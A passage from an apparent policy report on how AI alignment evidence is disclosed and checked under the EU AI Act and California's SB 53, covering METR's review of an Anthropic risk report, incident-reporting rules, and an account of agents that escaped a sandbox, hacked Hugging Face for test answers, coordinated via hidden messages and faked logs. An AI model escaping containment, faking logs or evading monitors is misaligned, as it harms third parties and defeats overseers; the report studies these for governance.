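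Seth and Sankarapu's paper is weakest in its account of what the law requires. SB 53 requires a developer to describe and summarise its risk assessments, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu say they are judging whether someone could verify the underlying claim, not whether a company has complied with the law, but then it is misleading to say that governance "demands" these claims. One of their main examples, Article 14 of the AI Act, covers high-risk systems such as hiring software, not frontier models in general. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties in California's earlier bill, SB 1047, but SB 53 has civil penalties of its own.

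None of this makes the behavioural tests adequate. A company can comply fully with SB 53 by publishing results that don't answer the important question, and readers may mistake those results for proof.

The paper answers several objections, including that regulators already accept probabilistic evidence for aircraft and medical devices and so could accept it for AI. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail much better than how AI systems fail, that physics limits the conditions in which aircraft operate, and that a wing doesn't behave differently because it is in a wind tunnel.

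Another objection is that interpretability is too immature to do any better. The authors largely agree, and propose a voluntary pilot instead of a legal requirement. A company would make a specific claim about its model and support it with a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to see whether its behaviour changes, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An independent evaluator would repeat all three on secure hardware and publish the outcome, whatever it was. The probe would need to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

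Requiring three kinds of evidence would make it harder for one misleading result to settle the matter. But the authors' example of a suitable claim, that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, is about safeguards rather than loss of control. The pilot excludes claims that an evaluator cannot score on a separate set of examples. This seems to rule out a general claim that a model has no hidden objectives, the kind of claim that prompted the proposal. The authors also think the simpler parts of the pilot are feasible only for models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and they consider the full version aspirational for models above 405 billion.

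If I were a regulator, I would give the most weight to research on AI control, which starts by assuming that a model may be misaligned. The company then asks whether its restrictions and monitoring would still stop the model from causing a disaster. The answer depends on the model's abilities rather than its aims, and testers are better at measuring abilities. Seth and Sankarapu object that control limits the risk only while the safeguards hold. That is true, and a model that underperformed in tests could make the safeguards look stronger than they are. But a regulator who wants to know whether a catastrophe is likely this year can learn more from a well-tested set of safeguards than from a high score for honesty.

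The authors say they would substantially revise their position if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone, or if pilots found that internal evidence was no better than well-designed behavioural tests at telling aligned models from misaligned ones.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed public attempt to argue that a real company's models are under control. It includes the company's models as of 15 July. The section on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall. The section covers the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely, for example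 by altering the results of safety research. Anthropic identifies eight ways this could happen, including sabotaging research, planting flaws in future models, operating outside the company's control and influencing government decisions.

Anthropic does not claim that its models are fully aligned. It divides misalignment into three types and makes a different argument about each.

| Type of misalignment | How likely or harmful Anthropic thinks it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
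|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has already seen it | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive: it would affect behaviour across many situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent: it would appear only in particular situations | The expected harm is low | Likely |

Much of this depends on another claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic uses to evaluate and restrain them. The fact that Anthropic has not seen severe misalignment is good evidence that there isn't any only if its models can't hide bad behaviour. Anthropic lists as limitations that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and that its models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

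Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. It had rated the same risk "very low" in its previous report.

METR published its assessment on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe it as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no tests of their own for this review. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

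METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but it did not accept that Anthropic's evidence established this. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

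METR agreed with the conclusion mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This weighting is reasonable because a misaligned model would have to carry out a long series of difficult steps without being stopped to cause a catastrophe. If it can't reliably do that, the risk is low even if its aims are bad, and a company can test for this inability directly. Evidence of good aims is less reliable, because it comes mostly from tests the model may recognise and from monitoring that may miss things. Limited capability also makes the alignment evidence more believable, since a less capable model is less able to fake good behaviour.

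The argument that METR reviewed did not include evidence from the AISI incident. Anthropic had not examined the transcripts from the incident when it published its report in August, and it released its assessment of them three days after METR's review appeared. The incident shows that evidence about a model's conduct can emerge after a company has settled on its rating, though it doesn't refute the conclusion that catastrophic risk was low.

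METR had reached a similar position in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. In both reviews, METR found the company's conclusion more convincing than the argument for it, largely because of what the models still couldn't do.

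### Present models and more capable ones

The argument that a model is safe because its capabilities are limited gets weaker as models improve. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from models of summer 2025 at "very low, but not fully negligible". In a later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic still rated the risk very low but said that it was higher than for previous models and that work on mitigations would have to speed up. By August 2026 the rating was "low". The assessed risk rose across these reports, but the ratings are judgements with no fixed scale, so they don't show how much it grew.

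Capability is also the easiest of these measurements to forecast. Suppose a company believes that a model would need a time horizon of 128 hours to defeat the company's safeguards. Its current model has a horizon of 16 hours, and horizons double every four months. The company then has three doublings left, or about a year. If its estimate of the current horizon is too low by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found possible, it has only about seven months. The company could plan around that range, but the 128-hour threshold would be much harder to justify than the doubling time.

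Propensity has no comparable trend line. A new training method can introduce a tendency that no earlier model had, so 1,000 trials without misbehavior on one model put no statistical limit on how often its successor will misbehave. Anthropic's report lists possible sudden changes with scale as one of its limitations. Companies may also have to rebuild probes for each new model, because its internal activity will be different.

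One can therefore consistently think well of current models and still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, considered most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about alignment in the future.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk of loss of control even for the next few months, because AI could start to improve itself much faster. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, says no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She adds that companies' training may simply teach models to do well on alignment benchmarks. She thinks companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague for auditors to verify, so outside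 investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

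## What companies must report and who can check it

A company's evaluation results reach regulators, outside evaluators and the public in different forms and at different times. The hypothetical coding agent discussed earlier has access to its own monitor. The table shows what its developer would have to disclose if the agent disabled the monitor in 50 of 1,000 ordinary tasks. The example assumes that the developer has signed the Code of Practice and is also a large frontier developer under SB 53.

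| Document | Recipient | Due | What it would have to disclose about the tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Report (Code) | AI Office | By the EU release, with a possible short extension | The result, the method and sample runs |
| Summary of the Model Report (Code) | Public | No fixed date | A high-level description, if a summary is necessary at all |
| Transparency report (SB 53) | Public | By the time of deployment | A summary, if the test was part of a catastrophic risk assessment under the developer's framework |
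| Internal-use summary (SB 53) | Cal OES, in confidence | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule | A summary, if the developer assessed tampering as a catastrophic risk from internal use |

### The Model Report and its public summary

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a Model Report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks. Loss of control is one of the four risks every developer must assess, so the developer would struggle to argue that 50 cases of tampering were irrelevant. The developer must also explain how it scored the test, how it elicited the model's abilities and, where possible, how the model's scores compare with people's.

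The five random samples that the Code requires from each evaluation would often miss the tampering. If the agent tampered in 5% of runs, five random runs would include no tampering about 77% of the time (0.95^5). The AI Office would need about 60 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. It can ask for more samples, and the developer must separately provide any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. An honest developer would therefore include some examples of tampering without being asked.

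Several other parts of the Model Report could contain evidence about alignment:

- a description of the model's propensities as well as its capabilities
- the ways people use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- the principles the model should follow, and which should take priority when they conflict
- the limitations of the developer's safety measures (the Code's example is that training on bad behaviour can make later instances harder to identify)
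- how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities, and the developer's plans for the next six months

The statement of principles is useful because evaluators can't measure misalignment with a developer's intent until the developer states that intent. If this developer has written that its agents must never interfere with monitoring, the AI Office can treat 50 cases of interference in 1,000 as a failure by the developer's own standard.

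The developer must also justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold. For example, the developer might argue that the tampering is acceptable because the agent can rarely avoid detection, and that this argument would fail if the agent avoided detection in more than 10% of attempts. The AI Office could then ask about that specific number later.

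The developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release the model. It can deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer promptly sends an interim version. The interim version must contain the justification for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed evaluation results. The AI Office might therefore not see the tampering figures until about three weeks after customers start using the agent.

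After release, the developer must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for example by a change in the model's propensities, a near miss, or a new evaluation method that casts doubt on earlier results. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer than a reference model.

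The public gets much less information. A signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the results, but a sentence such as "testing found some interference with monitoring, which our safeguards address" could describe either 5 cases in 1,000 or 50. A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer needs no public summary.

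Companies keep better records internally. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after release and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments. The AI Office could ask, for example, why the developer stopped after 1,000 trials.

### SB 53's published documents

California relies more on publication. A large developer must put its framework on its website and review it at least once a year. The framework describes the developer's methods on ten topics, and the developer reports the results later, in the transparency report for each new frontier model.

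The developer may put the transparency report inside a longer document such as a system card. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise in the report the catastrophic risk assessments it carried out under its framework. If the developer had committed in its framework to a tampering test as part of such an assessment, it would have to summarise the 50 cases. If its alignment researchers had run the same test as a separate study, it could argue that SB 53 did not require it to mention them.

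Under SB 53, the developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It doesn't have to send that version to the state. Under the Code, the AI Office receives the whole Model Report except what national security law requires the company to withhold.

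Seeing the material a company withholds from the public can change a reader's judgement. In METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld lowered METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

The Model Report and the transparency report are both due when a company releases a model. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when the developer makes it available to a third party, so a company could use a model internally for a year without publishing a transparency report on it. This rule leaves out models like Model 2, the unreleased model in Anthropic's August risk report, though Anthropic published an assessment of it anyway.

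The summaries for Cal OES partly fill this gap. The legislative digest of *SB 53* describes a confidential channel for submitting them and an exemption from California's public records law. New York's amended act imposes an equivalent reporting duty from January 2027, and the state's regulator could make rules specifying which figures a summary must contain.

A company's internal use of its AI models is potentially the best source of evidence about their alignment, because the models are doing real work. Staff also often have access to a more capable model than customers do, and that model has more chances to get around controls.

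To learn much from this evidence, a regulator needs to know how the company collected it. Suppose a company's agents complete 2 million internal tasks in a quarter. The company reviews a random 10% of them, and its reviewers catch half of the tampering in those tasks, finding four cases. The best estimate of the true number is 4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 80 cases, or one in every 25,000 tasks. Because this estimate is based on only four cases, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 20 to 200. A summary that reported only "four cases" would be accurate, but a reader at Cal OES could easily think the problem was 20 times smaller than it probably was.

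SB 53 does not require the company to report the number of tasks, the share it reviewed, the reviewers' detection rate or the number of cases. The company could send a paragraph concluding that catastrophic risk from internal use remains low, and Cal OES has no power under SB 53 to run its own test of the model. On a quarterly schedule, a company could also use a powerful new model for almost three months before Cal OES received a summary that covered it.

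### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office has had much stronger powers than Cal OES since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and require a company to reduce a risk. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the office could also restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*).

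The AI Office's power to evaluate models matters most for the choice of metric. The Act allows the office to use this power to investigate a systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has collected is not enough. If a company had never tested whether its coding agent tampers with monitors, the AI Office could run that test. It could also repeat a company's test with better elicitation and see whether the score changed.

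How often it can do so depends on its staff. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. A few days later, McNeil reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. In October, Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times report that put the AI safety unit at about 40. These figures probably describe much the same team, since adding 38 people to 36 would have made 74, well above the October figure.

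The Code's drafters expected about 5 to 15 providers to fall under its safety obligations, so a team of 40 would have about three to eight people for each. That is probably enough to read the Model Reports closely, but repeating the main evaluations for every new model would be much harder. The New York Times also found that the AI Office was still building the technical knowledge it needs. The office should get help from its outside contractors, who are developing tests for loss of control and the other required risks, and from the lead scientific adviser it appointed to support model testing.

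Some politicians want faster enforcement. Uuk reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

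Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has the fullest public account of those questions, from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. She did not name the companies. Some received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wanted to know:

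- how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model
- how much access they give to external evaluators
- how they respond to safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release

The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

As Virkkunen described them, the requests did not directly ask for alignment evidence. Virkkunen mentioned no question about whether models deceive their developers, resist correction or evade oversight. The question about theft comes closest, because it covers a model that copies itself out of the company. But a company could answer it by listing security controls, without testing whether its model would try to escape. The questions on external evaluators and monitoring could also produce alignment evidence, if the evaluations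 or monitoring include checks for misalignment. The additional Article 55 questions may have gone further than Virkkunen's summary.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, adds that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. In Dublin, Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. She had listed similar topics in August, so she may have been describing the same requests. Even so, a company that has to explain why its agent broke into another organisation will need records of what the agent did, and a list of security controls can't replace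 those.

The Act may not cover this conduct. The New York Times report that Uuk cites describes the OpenAI case as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also found legal experts questioning how far the AI Office's powers extend. Regnier responded to such doubts by saying that the Act is "fully enforced", but that doesn't settle whether it covers a model still in testing. If the exemption applies, the regulator with the strongest powers will have the least authority over a model during testing, when its developer knows least about how it behaves. A company that later sells the model in the EU must still submit a Model Report and take any incidents and near misses into account.

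The AI Office appears to be following the subject. At a meeting of the Act's advisory forum on 16 November, it presented a review of technological developments that covered incidents and the automation of AI research, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

A separate Commission team enforces the Digital Services Act, under which OpenAI will also have to assess ChatGPT's risks. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface recommends that the two teams connect their risk assessments, in a paper Uuk summarises in October's newsletter. At present, one team could learn that a chatbot misleads its users while the other, without knowing this, reads that the same model rarely deceives its developer.

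### Outside evaluators after release

One of the Code's more useful checks is that signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model once it is on the market, in addition to any outside testing before release. The evaluators get the most capable version on sale and the version with the fewest safeguards, along with each version's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), if available.

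The version of a model with the fewest safeguards is best for measuring what a misuser could achieve. The version on sale is at least as important for measuring alignment, because safety training may have changed how it behaves. Evaluators can use the chain of thought to check whether a model that behaved well had written that it might be in a test.

The Code also bars a company from retaliating against evaluators for testing its model or publishing what they find, as long as they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company's disclosure policy may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. An evaluator could therefore choose a metric the company had never used and publish an embarrassing result. However, the company sets the criteria for selecting evaluators, and it doesn't have to offer this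 access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

SB 53 has no equivalent. Outside researchers can test a model that is on sale, as any customer could, but they have no right to see its hidden reasoning or use a version without safeguards.

### California's penalties and false-statement rule

California's main enforcer is the Attorney General, who can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document or send its internal-use summary, or that breaks its own framework. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $600 million. A California court could penalise several violations at once, but the total would probably still be small for such a company, so embarrassment may deter it more than the fines.

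SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a frontier model or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from misleading people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither rule applies to a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent knew about the 50 cases but still announced that its agents "do not interfere with human oversight". The Attorney General could argue that this was a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk. The developer might reply that tampering with a log or a monitor endangered nobody and had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. That defence would be weak if the developer's own framework named such tampering as a warning sign. If the developer had made no public claim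 about tampering, the Attorney General would need to find another statement that was misleading because it left out the 50 cases.

The false-statement rule therefore encourages companies to be careful about what they say, but it doesn't specify what they must measure. Enforcing it also depends on someone discovering that a statement is false. Since the state doesn't routinely receive raw results, the Attorney General may first hear of a problem from an employee, a leak or an incident. The EU has set up a confidential whistleblower tool to help uncover such problems, and it can also fine a company for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request.

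In a Carnegie Endowment study, Singer and colleagues call California's approach "trust but verify". Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify what they say. Singer and colleagues present this as an answer to a dilemma, since acting too early may entrench ineffective policies, but waiting may leave the public unprotected from serious risks. The evidence companies disclose under SB 53 should help lawmakers decide what to require next.

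This is a good argument against writing today's benchmarks into law. But SB 53 relies far more on trusting companies than on checking their claims. Cal OES receives summaries, the public receives redacted documents, and nobody has a right to rerun a company's tests. The evidence will help lawmakers less if each company has measured something different and no outsider has checked the results.

The Carnegie study accepts that California should build on SB 53 by strengthening how it evaluates and assesses models, getting enough information about serious incidents and responding to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. It also treats the level of detail in companies' frameworks as an open question, and the answer could greatly affect the choice of metric. If California accepts a framework that promises only to "assess internal risks", the developer can pick a test later or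 avoid one. If the state expects the framework to name the test, the number of trials and the threshold, the developer still chooses all three but must commit to them publicly before seeing the results.

Few people have the expertise to do this work, and they move between companies and government. One member of the study's writing group now works at Cal OES, another works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. California's verification system will therefore need clear rules on independence.

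### California's new verification laws

In September 2026, after several AI models had escaped their tests, Governor Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that the order required state agencies to draft safety rules and revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The order also convened experts to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws. It did not itself change who chooses a company's metrics.

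The order told agencies to speed up work on two laws that Newsom had just signed. One of them, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which the Governor describes as bodies that can assess AI systems and models for safety and risk. A verifier must decide which tests to use and what result is good enough, so SB 813 could move some of these decisions away from the developer. For example, a verifier might require a propensity evaluation that the developer's framework left out.

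If developers could choose their own verifiers, a company that expected a poor result on tampering could hire an organisation that tested only for weapons and hacking. Minimum standards for verifiers would reduce this problem, especially if they required a test for each kind of catastrophic risk.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These auditors assess whether AI systems and models comply with state law. For SB 53, this would largely mean comparing a developer's conduct with its own framework. If a developer committed to 1,000 trials in its framework, an auditor could check that it ran all of them and did not discard any that went badly. Audits would make it harder to misreport results, though the developer would still choose the test.

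As the governor's office describes them, the two laws create a supply of qualified assessors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. California and New York had both earlier dropped mandatory audits from their frontier AI laws.

### State standards and limits on self-improvement

On 18 November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the report that Newsom's order called for. Its expert advisers were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, and the agency consulted Cal OES. According to the governor's summary, the report recommends that the state, instead of the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that companies be required to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

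The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The proposal for state standards would affect which metrics companies choose more than anything now in SB 53. California could require every developer to run the same test for tampering with oversight, with the same tools and the same minimum number of trials. The results would be easier to compare, and no company could skip the test because it expected to do badly. But the state would have to revise the test often, or developers would train their models to pass it. The state could instead require a result for each major risk and let approved verifiers choose the best current method. That requirement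 would need revising less often, but the results would be harder to compare.

Two details of the proposal would close gaps in the current law. Its standards would apply to all AI companies and could therefore cover capable models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Independent testing would also begin during training, so an outsider could examine a model while it was still in internal use, and California would no longer have to rely on the developer's own summary.

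The report also recommends that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and that the state have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. This could lead to a new kind of safety metric. For example, a verifier might start 500 agents in a secure copy of the company's systems, order a shutdown, and record how long the last agent took to stop and whether any had copied itself elsewhere. This would measure control more directly than an interview about the model's values, although a model that detected the drill might comply more readily than in a real emergency.

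The report's most ambitious recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The report also recommends that companies disclose how far they have automated their research. To enforce a cap, the state would have to choose how to measure self-improvement, and different measures could give very different results.

Suppose researchers at a laboratory spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI now writes 90% of that code and makes coding ten times faster. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 64, with four hours for coding and 60 for everything else, so research is about 1.6 times as fast. A cap of 80% on the share of code written by AI would already stop this laboratory from automating further, but a cap set at a doubling of research speed would still allow it to automate much more. Neither figure measures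 whether people still understand and approve the important decisions, which is closer to what the recommendation is meant to protect.

The state would also need the underlying evidence, which companies may want to keep from competitors, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October assessment of its automated research. SB 53 already allows developers to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A cap would be very hard to enforce unless California let its regulator or an approved verifier see the evidence withheld from the public.

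## Which incidents must be reported

Unlike Model Reports and transparency reports, incident reports depend on events. A company first has to notice that something has gone wrong, then decide whether it fits the legal definition. A duty to report a kind of event also gives the company a reason to keep the logs it would need to detect it. In 2026, AI models broke into the systems of several outside organisations. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), none of these break-ins clearly met the American states' definition.

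### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office. They must do so "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, as the law firm Freshfields explains:

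- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A serious incident can involve a single victim. If a chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself and he did, its provider could well have to report the death as one, even though such harm falls outside the Code's four required risks. The hard part would be deciding whether the chatbot led to the death, directly or indirectly.

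The Act's list covers hacking only if it causes one of the four outcomes. The Commission's guidelines also count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The Code sets a deadline for reporting these breaches, so its signatories have in effect accepted the wider reading. A provider that hasn't signed could argue that the Act's four outcomes are the whole list.

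| Event | Code's deadline for the first report | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Logs of what agents did on outside systems; a contact point for infrastructure operators |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out of the company | 5 days | Access logs for the model, outgoing network traffic, and records of the passwords and keys that agents used |
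| A person's death | 10 days | Conversation logs, complaints, police inquiries, lawsuits and news reports |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | The same, plus reports from businesses that build products on the model |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. If an agent breaks into a hospital's records on 1 March but the company doesn't trace the attack to its own model until 20 April, the first report is due on 25 April, eight weeks after the attack. A company whose logs let it trace the attack immediately would have had to report in early March.

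Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and the root cause, as far as the company knows them. The Commission has published a template for the reports. Filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal.

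The law is less clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents, but it covers high-risk systems such as hiring software and expressly leaves out the Article 55 duty. A provider of a general-purpose model therefore has no official guide to how much property damage is "serious".

A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, may affect a signatory's risk assessment and Model Report, but it does not need its own incident report. If a serious incident follows, the company's report should include any pattern of related near misses. For example, if a company's agent gained access to a power station's controls and then stopped, the company might have to rethink its risk assessment, but none of the Code's incident deadlines would clearly apply unless the access itself was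 a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Critical safety incidents in the states

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident the same way, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI. The definition has four categories, three of which apply only after someone has suffered harm.

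| Category | Harm required | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) | Death or bodily injury | Access logs for the weights, and some way to link a later injury to them |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Usage logs that connect the model to the event |
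| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | A record of each agent's actions and of failed attempts to stop it |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model, to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the model must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | Logs that the model cannot alter, and a second source to check its account against |

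Because of the harm requirement, if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft to California unless it led to an injury. The thieves could remove the model's safeguards and use it for months before anyone was hurt, and the developer might then have no way of knowing that its model had been used. An earlier version of SB 53 was broader, but the legislature limited some categories to incidents that result in harm, according to a California Assembly analysis.

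In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours for ordinary reports when their laws take effect at the start of 2027.

A Californian report has to contain only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could comply with two sentences:

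> On 3 March, a model in internal use hid its access to a restricted system from our staff. We consider this a critical safety incident because the model deceived us in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The state would not learn from this report how often the model had done the same thing before, how staff discovered it, or whether they had fixed the problem. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but SB 53 does not require one.

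Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. The agency must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the state may pass them to the legislature, the governor and the federal government.

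### The records behind an incident report

Most of the harm-based categories require a company to connect two sets of evidence. A hospital or bank knows that someone has attacked it but may not know who. The AI developer may know that one of its agents sent unusual traffic but not what effect it had. To match the two sets, the developer needs to record which model was running, what task it had, which outside systems it contacted and when. It also needs to keep those records long enough for a victim to report the attack.

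The deception category needs different evidence because the model's own account may be false. Suppose an agent reports that it ran tests on the company's servers and found no faults. If the servers have no record of the tests, the company has caught a false statement that it would have missed by reading only the agent's log. This check works only if the agent cannot also edit the servers' records.

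Even then, a false statement might be an honest mistake. The company could examine the agent's chain of thought for signs that it knew the statement was false, or repeat the task many times to see whether the errors always favour the agent. Staff would then have to judge whether the deception shows a greater risk of catastrophe, which they can't determine from logs alone.

### The Hugging Face break-in

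In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model could hack. Researchers had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and placed the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The models escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena write that no human appears to have told the models to do this.

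Many copies of the models worked together in the attack. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission and reported in late August that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs.

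OpenAI's monitoring didn't catch this. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes a security conference presentation in August, where two OpenAI employees said the message board was discovered about two months late, when heavy traffic from the models contributed to an unrelated outage. OpenAI removed the board and fixed the weaknesses that had allowed it, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days, and the break-in at Hugging Face followed.

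Some of the models had written in their chain of thought that they were doing something illegitimate. A person reading one of those records afterwards could have spotted the problem, but OpenAI had millions of records to search, and the first useful warning came from the infrastructure. A simple measurement such as traffic per agent may therefore be more useful for detecting incidents than a sophisticated analysis of the model's reasoning.

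Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July. Its co-founder Clément Delangue said the company had suspected a frontier laboratory was behind the attack, the German broadcaster DW reported. OpenAI confirmed it on 21 July.

### Why California did not require a report

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only SB 53's deception category could apply. An incident must meet every part of that category's definition.

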